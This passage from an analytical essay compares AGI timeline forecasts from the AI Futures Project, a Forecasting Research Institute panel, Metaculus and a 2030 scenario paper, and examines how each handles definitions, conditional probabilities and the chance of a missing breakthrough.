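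Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three forecasting methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because each method extrapolates a trend that depends on the same growth in compute and efficiency. A ceiling on present AI methods would therefore make all three forecasts wrong. The forecasters also chose many of the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results while doing so, but admit they could have been subconsciously biased.

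None of the three methods has a separate term for a missing breakthrough. The forecasters allow for it, along with everything else they may have overlooked, by adjusting the results. Eli Lifland makes his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone. He moved that date later too, to 2030, and he now thinks his guess looks more accurate than the model's.

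Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder from 70 to 60 percent by January 2030, and from nearly 90 to 80 percent by January 2035. His figures match a mixture with a weight of 0.8 on the model and 0.2 on a world where something is missing, in which the chance would be 20 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035. He doesn't describe his adjustment that way, and other weights would fit too, but it shows that an allowance for unknowns can have the same effect as the weight 1 − p.

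These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance that they do. If there were a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the Automated Coder past January 2030, Halstead's 60 percent would fall to 45 percent.

#### The Forecasting Research Institute panel

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May, panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

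The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. Assuming that it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. News reports could easily drop the condition. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median would fall in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians from separate questions is only approximate.)

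Even with p at zero, the ten-year example gives a 38 percent chance of AGI by 2036, almost twice the panel's figure for 2039, so doubts about present methods can't explain the whole difference. The panel must also expect breakthroughs to be rarer or less effective than the example does, or have a harder target in mind. The target probably explains part of the difference, since "every" occupation is a demanding standard and the panel's agreement could lag behind the technology.

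Near-term results suggest that the panel's forecasts are somewhat too slow. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR announced a result of 3.1 hours. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but if the task length doubles every seven months, which is slow by recent standards, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

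The panel median also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If three experts give AGI a 10, 20 and 90 percent chance by some date, the median is 20 percent but the average is 40. A mixture would use the average, which reflects how high the third expert's estimate is.

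The wording of scenarios can also affect the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes an earlier question that offered three scenarios for the end of 2030, because even the slowest one described something close to AGI. A panellist who expected less had no suitable option.

#### Metaculus and the OECD

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires one system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game. The second adds harder tests, such as assembling a model car. The four-year gap comes more from these definitions than from breakthroughs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also warns that skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry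 over to distant and radically new ones.

Hobbs and colleagues come closest to treating breakthroughs explicitly. Their paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and describes four scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | Part played by new methods | Length of software tasks AI completes half the time, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Nothing like the transformer appears | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Gradual gains as deep learning matures | 2 days |
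| Progress continues | Scaling continues, or innovations match those of the past decade | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI-assisted research combine | More than a month |

They assign no probabilities because they consider the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues". The first row is already out of date because METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, a month after publication.

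The paper also says it may be reasonable to expect more innovations "on the level of the transformer architecture" within five years, citing the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. That is poor support, because many small improvements could produce the same rate. The paper itself attributes only a little more than 10 percent of the gain to the transformer and the rest to many innovations combined.

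According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, these scenarios also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. A reader who finds the same range of futures in both documents has therefore not found two independent forecasts.

#### Definitions and dates side by side

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Result | How it handles a missing breakthrough |
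|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder, with no deliberate slowdown | 60% by January 2030 | General allowance for unknowns |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Left to each expert |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests | October 2032 | Left to each forecaster |
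| Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | Several levels of capability in 2030 | No probabilities | Separate scenarios |

The gap between 2030 and 2050 in this table is much larger than the real disagreement, because an AI that replaces programmers could exist for years before any system beats skilled professionals in every office job.

Some forecasts can't be compared. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the nine predictions in the State of AI Report 2026, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October. The last prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Each year's report includes grades for the previous year's predictions, and in the 2026 report two of the ten were marked correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But without a definition, nobody can say at the end of 2027 whether the AGI prediction came true, let alone whether present methods or a breakthrough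 produced AGI.
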